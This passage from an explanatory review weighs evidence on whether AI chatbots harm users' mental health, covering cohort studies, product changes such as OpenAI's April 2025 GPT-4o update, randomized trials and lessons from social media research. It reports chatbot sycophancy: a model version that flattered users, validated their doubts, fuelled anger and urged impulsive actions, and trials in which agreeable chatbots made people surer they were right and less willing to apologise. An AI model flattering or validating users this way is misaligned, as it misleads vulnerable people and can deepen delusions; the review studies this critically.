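The paper's title nevertheless says that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being". This claim combines two associations. People who used the chatbots more at the start also tended to use them more a year later, and people who used them more a year later had lower well-being at that time. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.03 for intensity, which is statistically significant but very small.

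The second step compares two answers from the same questionnaire. Someone whose marriage ends ten months after the first survey may be unhappy by the second and talk to a chatbot every evening. Adjusting for their well-being at the start doesn't help, because they were happily married then. In the statistical model, the evening chats will count as a reason for the unhappiness, even if the divorce explains both.

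Zhang and colleagues checked how much this timing matters by replacing use at follow-up with simulated values that mixed it with use at the start. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as use at the start was given more weight. They regard this as a sign that the finding is robust. One would also expect the association to weaken if unhappiness led people to use chatbots, or if chatbots lowered well-being for only a few weeks.

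The explanation that chatbots displace human company has the same weakness. People who used the chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people turned to the chatbot before or after they began seeing others less.

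### What happens when most people drop out

Only 439 of the 1,182 people (37%) completed the second survey. About 700 of the others had left Prolific, the site where the researchers had recruited them. About nine in ten of those the researchers could still contact took part. But people who were heavier users at the start were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being.

Dropout can hide a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 heavy users and 10 of 100 light users get worse over a year. If 40% of each group returns for the second survey, except that only 20% of the heavy users who got worse do, the survey will find that 4 of 36 heavy users (11%) and 4 of 40 light users (10%) got worse, almost erasing the doubled risk. If heavy users who were doing well had lost interest and dropped out instead, the study would exaggerate the risk.

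The team again used a Heckman correction, this time including the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, a variable its earlier survey lacked. That number strongly predicted whether people returned and may have little to do with their well-being, which makes the correction more credible. However, someone who fills in thousands of paid surveys may be short of work or money, which affects well-being.

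Dropout can also make people appear to get worse over time. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. At least part of the fall occurred because happier people were less likely to return.

### Other studies that follow people

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year to test whether loneliness predicted social use of chatbots and whether such use predicted loneliness. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed every survey. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people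 who increased such use felt more isolated four months after the increase.

The second result appeared when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that feelings of isolation change more easily than people's stable view of their social lives. That is plausible, but so is chance, since only one of the two measures showed an effect. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

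A third study, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), found no effect on depression. It used target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomized trial they would like to run, then find people in existing data who resemble its two groups and weight them so that the groups are as similar as possible at the start. Here one group used AI at least several times a week and the other used it less. At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59).

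An average increase of more than about 0.6 points therefore looks unlikely. HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression* quotes the researchers' view that confounding may explain earlier findings from one-time surveys. But the researchers say they can't rule out large effects in a very small group. If one frequent user in 1,000 became 15 points worse, the average would rise by only 0.015 points. Only 3,109 of the study's 19,099 participants returned, an even greater loss than in the Character.AI survey. Its data also end in January 2025, before most known cases of AI-related delusions.

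| Study | Surveys | People who stayed | Did earlier use predict a worse outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues, depression survey | One | Not applicable | Cannot tell |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two, 12 months apart | 439 of 1,182 | Not directly |
| Folk and Dunn | Four in 12 months | 979 of 2,149 completed all | Yes for isolation, no for social connection |
| Perlis and colleagues, emulated trial | Three waves in seven months | 3,109 of 19,099 | No |

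None of these studies measured delusions, and none could have followed enough people to detect an increase in them. If 27 in 100,000 people normally develop a first psychosis in a year, researchers would need to follow roughly 90,000 heavy users and 90,000 others for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk.

### When the company changes the chatbot

Another approach is to use changes that companies make to their products. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes people's exposure whatever their state of mind. A manic user may choose to chat all night, but does not choose the day on which OpenAI replaces the model. Several changes could serve this purpose:

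| Date | Change | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | The number of users is growing fast |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT's memory starts to draw on all past conversations | The next change comes in the same month |
| 25–28 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a more sycophantic GPT-4o and begins to withdraw it | The version lasts only a few days |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | Paying users soon get GPT-4o back |
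| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Teenagers can switch to other chatbots |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | Those still using it had mostly chosen to |

The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 is the clearest change in sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. A delusional spiral that lasted for weeks must also have involved another version, so this update alone can't explain it.

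Nobody could have seen the GPT‑4o update's effect on psychosis in health statistics either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. At the usual rate of first psychosis, a 10% increase among them over the update's three days would have added only about 110 cases.

Users' reactions to later model changes show how attached some of them were to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found relational attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) from the campaign to keep the model. This is evidence of dependence, though only among people upset enough to post. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the switch to GPT-5 as a natural experiment and looks at the first 48 hours. Two days is long enough to observe grief over losing a companion, but not to learn whether people are better or worse off without it.

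The switch soon stopped being a clean experiment. The timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* shows that OpenAI responded to the complaints by restoring GPT-4o for paying users. From then on, GPT-4o's users were people who wanted it back and could pay. The final withdrawal affected this group most. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that software developers lost access to GPT-4o in February 2026.

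### Do the known cases follow GPT-4o?

The 185 accounts that Morrin and co-workers analysed suggest a link between harm and the events of April 2025. Only 86 include a date for when the harm began, but most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* mentions the sycophantic update, the expanded memory and growing use as possible reasons.

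The limited reporting period could also produce this cluster. The Human Line Project's form collected the reports from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. Suppose that nine people are harmed every month, with no change in risk, and that each reports it zero to eight months later, with every delay equally likely. A form open from August to January would then receive reports from 9 people harmed in the first quarter of 2025, 17 in the second, 17 in the third and 9 in the fourth. Most people harmed early in the year would have stopped looking for somewhere to report it before the form opened, and many harmed late in the year would not yet have reported it when the form closed.

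Press coverage would strengthen this pattern. Someone who read about Allan Brooks in August 2025 might recognize what had happened to them in June but not connect it with an episode from 2023. If cases rose with the number of users, we would expect still more in late 2025. The small number of onsets in those months doesn't rule this out, because the form may have closed before people affected then had reported.

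The Vanderbilt records cover a longer period of about 40 months, 23 of them after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues report that clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases in those 23 months. At a constant rate, only about 16 would have fallen after the release, so the increase is probably real.

But far more people were using chatbots by then. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users before the release and 500 million afterwards. If the cases simply followed the number of users, the share after the release would be:

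(23 × 500) / (23 × 500 + 17 × 100) ≈ 87%

That is about 24 of the 28 cases, the number the researchers found. ChatGPT also appears by name in only 15 of the cases, and clinicians became more aware of the problem over the same period. Bergson and colleagues note the coincidence with GPT-4o's sycophancy but say their design cannot establish causation.

It is less likely that chatbots in general became more flattering. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no trend towards more sycophancy with later release dates. However, the test used only opening messages, so it would miss models that become sycophantic during long conversations.

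### Looking for a break in the trend

An interrupted time series handles growth better than a simple count before and after. Researchers measure a rate at regular intervals, extend the earlier trend beyond the date of the change, and compare the result with what happened:

rate in week *t* = a + b × *t* + c × (1 after the change, otherwise 0) + d × (weeks since the change)

Here b is the old trend, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in slope. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 users have a first delusional conversation in the week of an update, and that this rate had been rising by 0.1 a week. Ten weeks later, the old trend would give a rate of 21. If the actual rate is 26, it has risen by 6 since the update, but only 5 of that is above the old trend.

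In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version to 137,154 posts from the largest online forum about ChatGPT. The shares of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it both began to rise around GPT-4o's release. This was long before the press covered the subject, and nobody had asked the users to report harm, so neither press coverage nor the start of data collection can explain the rise. Growth in the number of users alone can't explain it either, because these are shares of all posts.

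The date is less certain than it looks, because the statistical model allowed the trend to bend only on the dates of twelve major releases. A rise that began a few weeks after GPT-4o appeared would still show up as a bend at its release. The trend in posts about AI sentience bends at the next date on the list, 30 July 2024, when OpenAI released a new voice mode. Dai and colleagues say they make no formal causal claims. They also point out that people post about what seems worth posting, and a post expressing gratitude for a chatbot's support does not report harm.

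*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used an interrupted time series to study the tone of posts on a forum for people with AI partners before and after GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. Before the release, the tone had been growing slightly more positive each day. The immediate change after the release was small, but the tone then became steadily more negative. OpenAI made other changes in the following months, and different people may have joined or left the forum, so the later decline is weaker evidence about GPT-5 than a sudden drop would have been. The decline also reflects the mood of people who missed their AI companions, and some of those people may have been better off without them.

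To study harm this way, researchers would need weekly counts of new crises per user, collected the same way before and after the change. The same counts for another company's chatbot would help, because press coverage would affect both chatbots but the update would affect only one. The withdrawal of the April update allows another check, since an effect that began with the update should fade after the withdrawal.

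### Comparing people with themselves

Dated logs are most useful in a case-crossover study, in which researchers compare the period just before a person's crisis with an earlier period in the same person's life. This design doesn't need data from unharmed users. Epidemiologists have used it to study whether exertion triggers heart attacks. A person's genes, childhood and long-standing diagnoses are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference between the two periods.

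Suppose 40 affected users donate complete logs. For each person, researchers compare the two weeks before the first delusional message with a two-week period three months earlier, and check whether more than half of the chatbot's replies in each period were sycophantic. If this was true only in the later period for 18 people and only in the earlier period for six, the odds ratio is 18/6, or 3. The other 16 had the same exposure in both periods, so they don't affect the result.

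This design controls for differences between people but not for changes within a person. Someone in the early stages of mania may write things that draw more flattery from the chatbot, which would raise the odds ratio even if the flattery were harmless. Researchers would do better to study an exposure that the user can't influence, such as the version of the model. But everyone's version changes on about the same date, so they would also need dated logs from ordinary users to show what else changed then.

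Researchers could do part of this with the logs they already have. They could check whether ChatGPT's replies became more sycophantic between 25 and 28 April 2025, and whether the same users then wrote more delusional messages than in the weeks before and after. The 300 ordinary users Karnam and colleagues studied could provide the comparison. Of the 19 affected users, at most the 11 who sent files in ChatGPT's own formats would be suitable, and only if they were already using ChatGPT that month.

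Changes that reach some users before others would be even more informative. ChatGPT's wider memory reached paying users before free users. The two groups already differed in many ways before the rollout, but researchers could compare how much each group changed. Character.AI's limits allow a similar comparison between 17-year-olds, who lost open-ended chats, and 18-year-olds, who kept them. No published study appears to have used this comparison to measure harm, and one that did would have to find out how many of the 17-year-olds had given a false age or moved to another chatbot.

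## What can randomized trials detect?

In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants to chatbots at random. A person who is becoming manic may chat all night and draw more flattery from the chatbot, but their mania doesn't affect which group they are in. If 20 of 1,000 participants are about to become manic, about 10 will land in each group, even if the researchers can't identify them. If few people drop out, a later difference between the groups must come from the chatbot or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would usually produce. Even a complete chat log doesn't allow this inference, because the user decided when to open the chatbot, what to tell it and when to stop.

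This protection applies only to factors assigned at random. Participants in a trial still make many choices, and published reports often present findings based on those choices alongside the randomized results.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the trial alongside the usage study by Phang and colleagues. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice). People used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day.

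The most quoted result is that heavier users ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being assigned a time at random. This result therefore has the same weakness as those of the cohort studies, even though it comes from a trial. A break-up during the month, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

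The trial randomly assigned whether people used text or one of two voices, and what kind of topic they discussed. People using either voice ended slightly less lonely than those using text (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) and less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics (0.03), but less dependent.

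Even these small differences are not purely randomized, because Fang and colleagues compared people with equal daily use, and the assignment had changed how much people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Suppose that lonelier people talk for longer, and that a voice adds two minutes a day for everyone without affecting loneliness. Voice users who talk for six minutes would then have talked for only four with text, so they will be less lonely on average than text users who talk for six, and the voice will seem to have helped. Comparing everyone assigned to a voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked, would avoid this problem.

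Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this, since the trial had no group without a chatbot. The trial can compare versions of ChatGPT with each other, but it can't show how using ChatGPT compares with using no chatbot.

### Measured doses of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomized how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set the dose of relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Multiplying the pattern by 1 made the chatbot joke, confide and claim to have feelings,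 while multiplying it by −1 made it cold and formal. The five doses were multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

People liked the chatbot most, grew most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future at a dose of 0.5. All three measures were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, closer to the peak than to either end of the range. A survey designed to detect harm that rises steadily with a chatbot's warmth could therefore miss a real effect.

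The warm versions made people about six points sadder than the cold versions did, on a 100-point scale, when each week's conversations ended. People found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points in the first session and by four in the twentieth. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

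Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which they call a dependency profile. It appeared in 23% of participants. They report a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that one additional person shows the profile for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. This number is 1 divided by the difference in risk, so it corresponds to about 25% of people with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one:

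1 / (0.25 − 0.21) ≈ 23, before rounding the two percentages

The profile describes how questionnaire answers changed over a month. It is not a diagnosis, so it does not show that one user in 23 becomes addicted.

The trial finding closest to the donated logs is that, after a month, people with warm chatbots gave answers about five points higher, out of 100, when asked whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. All 19 affected users in the logs studied by Moore and colleagues treated the chatbot as sentient, and this trial shows that a chatbot's manner can push ordinary people slightly in that direction. Most participants still did not believe that AI is sentient. Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, so either warmth or agreement could have caused the change.

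Kirk and colleagues did not randomize the amount of use. They compared the month-long group with 1,506 people who had only one session, and found that the month-long group had twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end. But the two groups had joined separate studies, and Kirk and colleagues say that the comparison is not causal.

### Flattery and memory

A single conversation can change how sure people are that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.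 They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, so they could not tell how much flattery raised people's conviction and how much disapproval lowered it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproval.

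Certainty also stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, although the feedback-loop hypothesis predicts a rise. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the chatbot forgot each conversation and people usually had no reason to return to the same belief, whereas a delusional spiral can develop one idea over thousands of messages.

Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic version reduced people's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with their social interactions averaged 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Each difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. People felt better right after a conversation with the sycophantic version than after one with the neutral or challenging version, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on their broader emotional well-being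 or the time they spent with others.

Trials have found less evidence that memory matters, although Micky Small and others blame it for their spirals. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received the user's answers to a survey, and a third received no information about the user. People felt no closer to the versions that had information about them, nor did they accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. The amount of personal information people revealed did rise faster from day to day with the memory version. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had mostly no effect. But these trials involved short conversations over a few days or weeks, so they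 are a poor test of a memory that draws on two years of someone's life.

People in all three of Akbulut and colleagues' groups felt closer to the chatbot by the fifth day. In two of the groups, they also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not establish whether the chatbot caused that decline.

### Trials that found a benefit

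*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers. The trial gave 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating problems access to Therabot for four weeks and compared them with 104 who had no access. *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average and anxiety by 31%.

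These percentages describe changes within the Therabot group, not the effect of Therabot. People often join such a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would improve anyway. If depression symptoms had fallen by 20% in the control group, for example, Therabot's effect would be only the remaining 31 percentage points.

An ordinary chatbot may help too. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 people to ChatGPT, a therapy app or no chatbot for three weeks. Depression scores fell by over 0.4 standard deviations more in each chatbot group than in the group without one. A second depression scale showed no significant effect. People who knew they were receiving help may also have expected to feel better.

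A trial can reduce that problem by giving the comparison group something else to do. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

### Paying people to stop

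Most people who might join a trial already use chatbots, so researchers can also randomize who stops. This resembles dechallenge, in which doctors stop a drug they suspect of causing a symptom, except that a control group shows what would have happened anyway. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

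Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using AI for two weeks than in the control group. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the effect could be close to zero. People who stopped also spent more time with others, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. They were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after the trial ended. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

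This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier, but it has weaknesses. Only 74% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the group assigned to stop for two weeks. Everyone knew which group they were in, and about a fifth of those assigned to stop who completed the survey had used AI anyway.

Heavier daily users in the trial also showed no sign of benefiting more from stopping. People with older accounts did benefit more, but the trial did not randomize account age. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who believes that a chatbot is their soulmate would probably refuse, so we can learn little from the trial about the users whose dependence is most worrying.

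### Why trials miss rare harm

Suppose that none of the 981 people in the trial by Fang and colleagues became psychotic. Psychosis was not among its main outcomes, but even if the researchers had checked everyone, a harm that strikes one user in 1,000 could easily have been absent. If each person has a probability p of coming to harm, the chance that all 981 escape is (1 − p)^981. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%:

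p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 981 ≈ 3/981 ≈ 0.31%

Statisticians call this 3/*n* limit the rule of three. It also applies to a classifier's false alarms. Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, 0.31% would be about 2.7 million people.

| Trial | People who used a chatbot | Length | Highest rate of a harm that could leave no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated use | 1,996 | Four weeks | 0.15% |
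| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five days | 0.30% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | 0.31% |
| Heinz and colleagues | 106 | Four weeks | 2.8% |
| Kuta and colleagues | 104 | Three weeks | 2.9% |

The last row applies to Kuta and colleagues' report of no adverse events. That result is reassuring about common problems but compatible with serious harm to one user in 35.

Illness that would have occurred anyway makes harm harder to detect. At the usual rate of 27 first psychoses per 100,000 people a year, one would expect 0.02 cases among 981 people in 28 days. Even if chatbots multiplied that risk by ten, the chance of seeing no cases would be 82%.

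To detect an increase, researchers need enough cases in both groups. Suppose that a harm affects one person in 10,000 without the chatbot (p₁) and two in 10,000 with it (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 235,000

If a risk doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a trial with 235,000 people per group would produce about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 to each person who completed all their surveys. At that rate, paying 470,000 people would cost more than $10 million. Detecting even a tenfold increase, from one in 10,000 to ten in 10,000, would require about 11,000 people per group.

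Only a chatbot company could easily run a trial of this size. When it introduces a new model gradually, it could randomly choose which users get it first. Two groups of 235,000 would together make up about 0.05% of ChatGPT's weekly users. To learn who fell ill, the company would also need users' consent and either access to their health records or repeated surveys.

### Who takes part, and for how long

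Trials often exclude many of the people most likely to have a severe reaction. Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, a registry entry for the Therabot trial, excludes anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Kuta and colleagues excluded everyone in psychiatric treatment. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the rates in the table apply only to people like those who took part.

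The exposure is also small. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 5.32 minutes a day on ChatGPT, or about two and a half hours over four weeks. The 981 participants and the chatbot exchanged just over 300,000 messages, while one donor to Moore and colleagues contributed 121,415. Ibrahim and colleagues capped each conversation at 20 turns. James was in his delusion for nine weeks, more than twice the longest period of use in these trials.

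People who are harmed may also drop out before a trial ends. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five sessions, which excluded 108 of the 1,107 who completed the first. Dropout rates were similar in all three groups, which makes a bias between them less likely, but the results would not include someone who quit because a conversation badly upset them on the second day.

Several trials used models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, so their results are a poor guide to current products. The models' age matters less for explaining the donated logs, since GPT-4o wrote many of the replies in them. But Fang and colleagues published their results a month before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, so their participants never used that version.

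Ethical safeguards also limit what a trial can observe. No ethics board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions. In the preprint of their sycophancy experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live conversations to limit distress. In a pilot for the trial of personalized chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model escalate the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. They were right to do so, but the change removed a potentially harmful behaviour from the trial.

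The Therabot team also monitored its participants. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. A good outcome under such supervision does not establish that the same chatbot would be safe for someone using it alone.

### Small averages and severe harm

A chatbot can help most of its users and still do terrible harm to a few. Suppose that 999 people in 1,000 improve by 0.05 standard deviations and the other gets worse by three. The average change is:

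0.999 × 0.05 − 0.001 × 3 ≈ +0.047

A large enough trial would correctly show a small average benefit. The interval that Kirk and colleagues give for emotional health is also consistent with severe harm to a small share of users. If warm chatbots lowered emotional health by three standard deviations in one person in 60 and affected nobody else, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is at the edge of that interval.

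A severe case in a donated log does not show that the average user is worse off. Nor can a small average effect on loneliness be treated as a mild form of psychosis, because the two are different kinds of harm. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is a different concern from the one affected users raise, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

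### What a trial could measure instead

Trials can do more to explain severe harm if they measure common steps that might lead to it. Researchers can measure how strongly ordinary people hold a belief, how much they rely on the chatbot and how willing they are to seek help. If a chatbot reduced the share of people willing to see a doctor about a worrying symptom from 50% to 40%, a trial would need only about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

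Such a trial could test parts of the feedback loop for which logs provide only suggestive evidence. Researchers could give people a harmless false idea, such as a flawed solution to a puzzle, and let them discuss it for several weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or gently sceptical chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. They could then measure how strongly people come to believe the idea and whether they check it elsewhere, as Allan Brooks eventually did with Gemini. They could also compare ways for the chatbot to disagree, since Mehta and colleagues could not tell which replies would have helped the users in their logs.

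A change in one of these steps would not prove that the chatbot causes the illness. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death, until a trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Similarly, a chatbot might make people surer of a puzzle solution without ever making anyone delusional. But if sycophancy did not raise conviction even after weeks of conversation about the same idea, the feedback-loop hypothesis would be much harder to defend, at least for people who were well when they started.

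## What did social media research learn from the same kinds of evidence?

Researchers had argued about social media and mental health for more than a decade before anyone collected logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The social media researchers used the same kinds of evidence, from one girl's account data to large randomized trials, and some of what they learned applies to chatbots.

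### One girl's Instagram account

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. Her inquest, the hearing at which a coroner in England establishes how someone died, did not finish until September 2022, partly because the platforms were slow to hand over her data. In her last six months, Molly liked, saved or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them (13%, or 11 to 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

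These counts leave out posts that she scrolled past without responding. According to the BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict*, the court also saw only a small sample of the thousands of images that algorithms had served her. But the data established beyond dispute that she had seen a great deal of such material. A Meta executive told the inquest that much of it was safe for teenagers, so the remaining argument was about how it had affected Molly.

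The coroner, Andrew Walker, made his concluding remarks on 30 September, and The Independent (2022) printed them in full. He found it likely that the material had harmed Molly's mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". *Social media and online suicide content contributed to Molly Russell's death* (O'Sullivan, 2022) reports that he did not think it "safe" to consider suicide as a conclusion. Instead, he attributed her death to self-harm while she was suffering from depression and the effects of what she had seen online.

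"More than minimal" is a low standard that a cause can meet without being the main one, and Walker did not have to decide whether Molly would have lived without Instagram. He also had no comparison group, so he had to infer the effect from the content of the posts, her age, her illness and expert opinion. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from the family's solicitors, includes his remark that depression is common in children of her age. Her depression may have drawn her to the posts, after which the algorithms supplied more of them. Walker's wording allows for this, because he said she was already ill when she saw them.

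Walker could still act on the finding and ask for changes without knowing how many teenagers Instagram had harmed. Coroners can write to anyone who might be able to prevent similar deaths. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) lists the recipients of his report as Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and a government department, and all five replied.

### Collecting feeds from volunteers

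Most researchers can't get data through a court, so they ask volunteers for it. At first they often used browser extensions, which copy what appears on a person's screen. Before the German election of 2017, more than 4,000 people let the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch collect their Google search results this way. Companies can obstruct such projects. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch ended a similar study of Instagram, saying that Facebook had threatened it. That same year, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using an extension to study political advertising.

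The right of access under the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, gave researchers another way to get users' data, but they depend on what the company includes in the download. A browser extension can record every video that YouTube recommends to someone, while a download may list only the videos they watched.

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, one of the largest donation projects about harm, used a browser extension that let people report videos they wished they had not watched. Of the 37,380 people who installed it, 1,662 (4.4%) sent a total of 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. The others may have regretted nothing, or they may have forgotten about the extension, so the number of reports doesn't show how often people regret what they watch on YouTube.

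According to the Daily Dot, 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. A YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for about 70% of all viewing time. A share of complaints means little without the corresponding share of all viewing. Mozilla also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is more informative because it includes a comparison.

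In September 2022, Mozilla published a second study, on how much control people have over YouTube's recommendations. This time the extension added a button for rejecting a video, and Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups that determined which signal, if any, the button sent to YouTube. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while a dislike prevented 12%. The volunteers were no more typical of YouTube users than before, but random assignment made the groups comparable. Researchers could run a similar experiment with people who agree to share their chatbot logs, for instance by switching the chatbot's memory on or off at random.

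Academic studies of data donation have repeatedly found that many more people agree to donate than actually do. Donors have to request a file, wait for it, find it and upload it. People who worry about privacy or are less confident with technology are more likely to decline or give up. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with Character.AI users, even though they offered $20.

### What people report and what their devices record

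Most studies of social media ask people how much they use it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) compared such answers with automatic records of use. Across 106 results from earlier studies, the average correlation was only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Questionnaires about problematic use, which ask for instance whether someone feels unable to stop, correlated even less strongly with the records, at 0.25.

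If the errors are random, they make any link between use and health look weaker than it is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × 0.38

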